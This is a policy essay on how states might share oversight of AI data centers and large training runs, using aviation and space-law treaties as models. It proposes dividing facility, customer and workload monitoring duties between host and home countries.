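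In aviation, one government can transfer oversight of an aircraft to another. The country that registers an aircraft normally has to certify it as airworthy and license its crew, which is difficult if an Irish-registered plane spends ten years with an Indian airline. The *Manual on the implementation of Article 83 bis* (2017), published by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, describes this arrangement as "split oversight responsibility". Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention lets Ireland transfer some or all of these duties to India by agreement, after which Ireland is no longer responsible for them. Other member states have to recognise the transfer once the two governments have either registered and published their agreement or notified those states directly. The article took effect in 1997 and had 166 parties by October 2015, according to ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization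 and Article 83 bis* (2015).

The UAE could use a similar agreement to make the United States responsible for checking Microsoft's customer records, and other governments would know whom to ask. But an aircraft has a registration number and usually one operator, whereas a data center may have thousands of customers. Transferring responsibility makes sense in aviation because the airline's home country can usually inspect the plane more easily. A data center operator's home state has easier access to the records but not to the building, so the UAE should not be able to transfer all of its responsibilities.

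Space law places more responsibility on the home state. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state answers for its companies' activities in space and must authorise and continually supervise them. The Liability Convention of 1972 also makes a state liable for damage caused by rockets launched from its territory. Rocket Lab, an American company, launches rockets from New Zealand. If one crashed into a town in Chile, Chile could probably claim the full cost from either the United States or New Zealand, and the two could divide it between themselves.

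Under this approach, the United States could not avoid responsibility by having its companies train models abroad. But governments can individually license a few hundred launches a year, while a large cloud company may start thousands of jobs in a day. Liability also requires damage, and the start-up could break the training limit without yet harming anyone. If its model later caused a catastrophe, compensation would be a poor remedy.

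### A division by level of monitoring

A workable agreement could combine all three. The host state would account for the hardware, the home state would answer for its operator, and the two states could transfer duties to each other by public notice. The table assumes that both states have joined the agreement.

| Level | State with the main duty | What it must do | What the other state must provide |
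|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Host | Register sites and chips, meter their power, and admit inspectors | Shipment records with serial numbers |
| Customer | Home | Make the operator identify large customers, and audit its records | Company ownership records |
| Workload | Home | Make the operator report large runs in advance and stop forbidden ones | Power readings, and a power cut as a last resort |

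The operator should send its reports to both governments and to the agreement's inspectors, so that the host can compare them with its own meter readings. Until the two states publish their division of duties, each should answer in full for the computing, as New Zealand and the United States would for a rocket. This default would give them a strong incentive to settle the details, and it would help prevent a gap in responsibility if one of them thought "jurisdiction" meant only territory.

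The customer's government also needs a duty, because a customer can split a training run between operators. The start-up could train for 73 days on Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi, then move the half-finished model to 20,000 H100s that a Malaysian company operated in Johor. Neither operator would carry out more than 5 × 10^25 operations, but the whole run would reach the limit. France should therefore require the start-up to declare its total computing across all providers, and the inspectors should check that figure against the sum of the operators' reports.

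In the original case, all the computing takes place at Microsoft's site. If Microsoft never reported the run and American officials never audited its records, the United States would be in breach. The UAE would have met its duty if its chip register was accurate and it had promptly passed on the readings from its meter. If it had received the readings but not passed them on, it would also be in breach. If Microsoft had reported the run but the UAE had kept the inspectors out, the UAE would answer for the refusal, although the United States would still have to make Microsoft stop the run.

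The division of duties depends on the operator. If G42 ran the same chips, the UAE would be both host and home state and would have all the duties in the table. The United States would still have to provide the shipment records and could attach conditions to the next licence. If a company's home state had not joined the agreement, the host would have to take on all the duties itself or refuse to let the company operate there.

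Government customers would be the hardest to handle. If the US military rented the 20,000 chips from Microsoft, the US government would be supervising its own secret project, and the UAE might see only the power readings. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, which might make the agreement acceptable to armed forces. The UAE could still refuse to host a military run unless the agreement's inspectors could verify its size.
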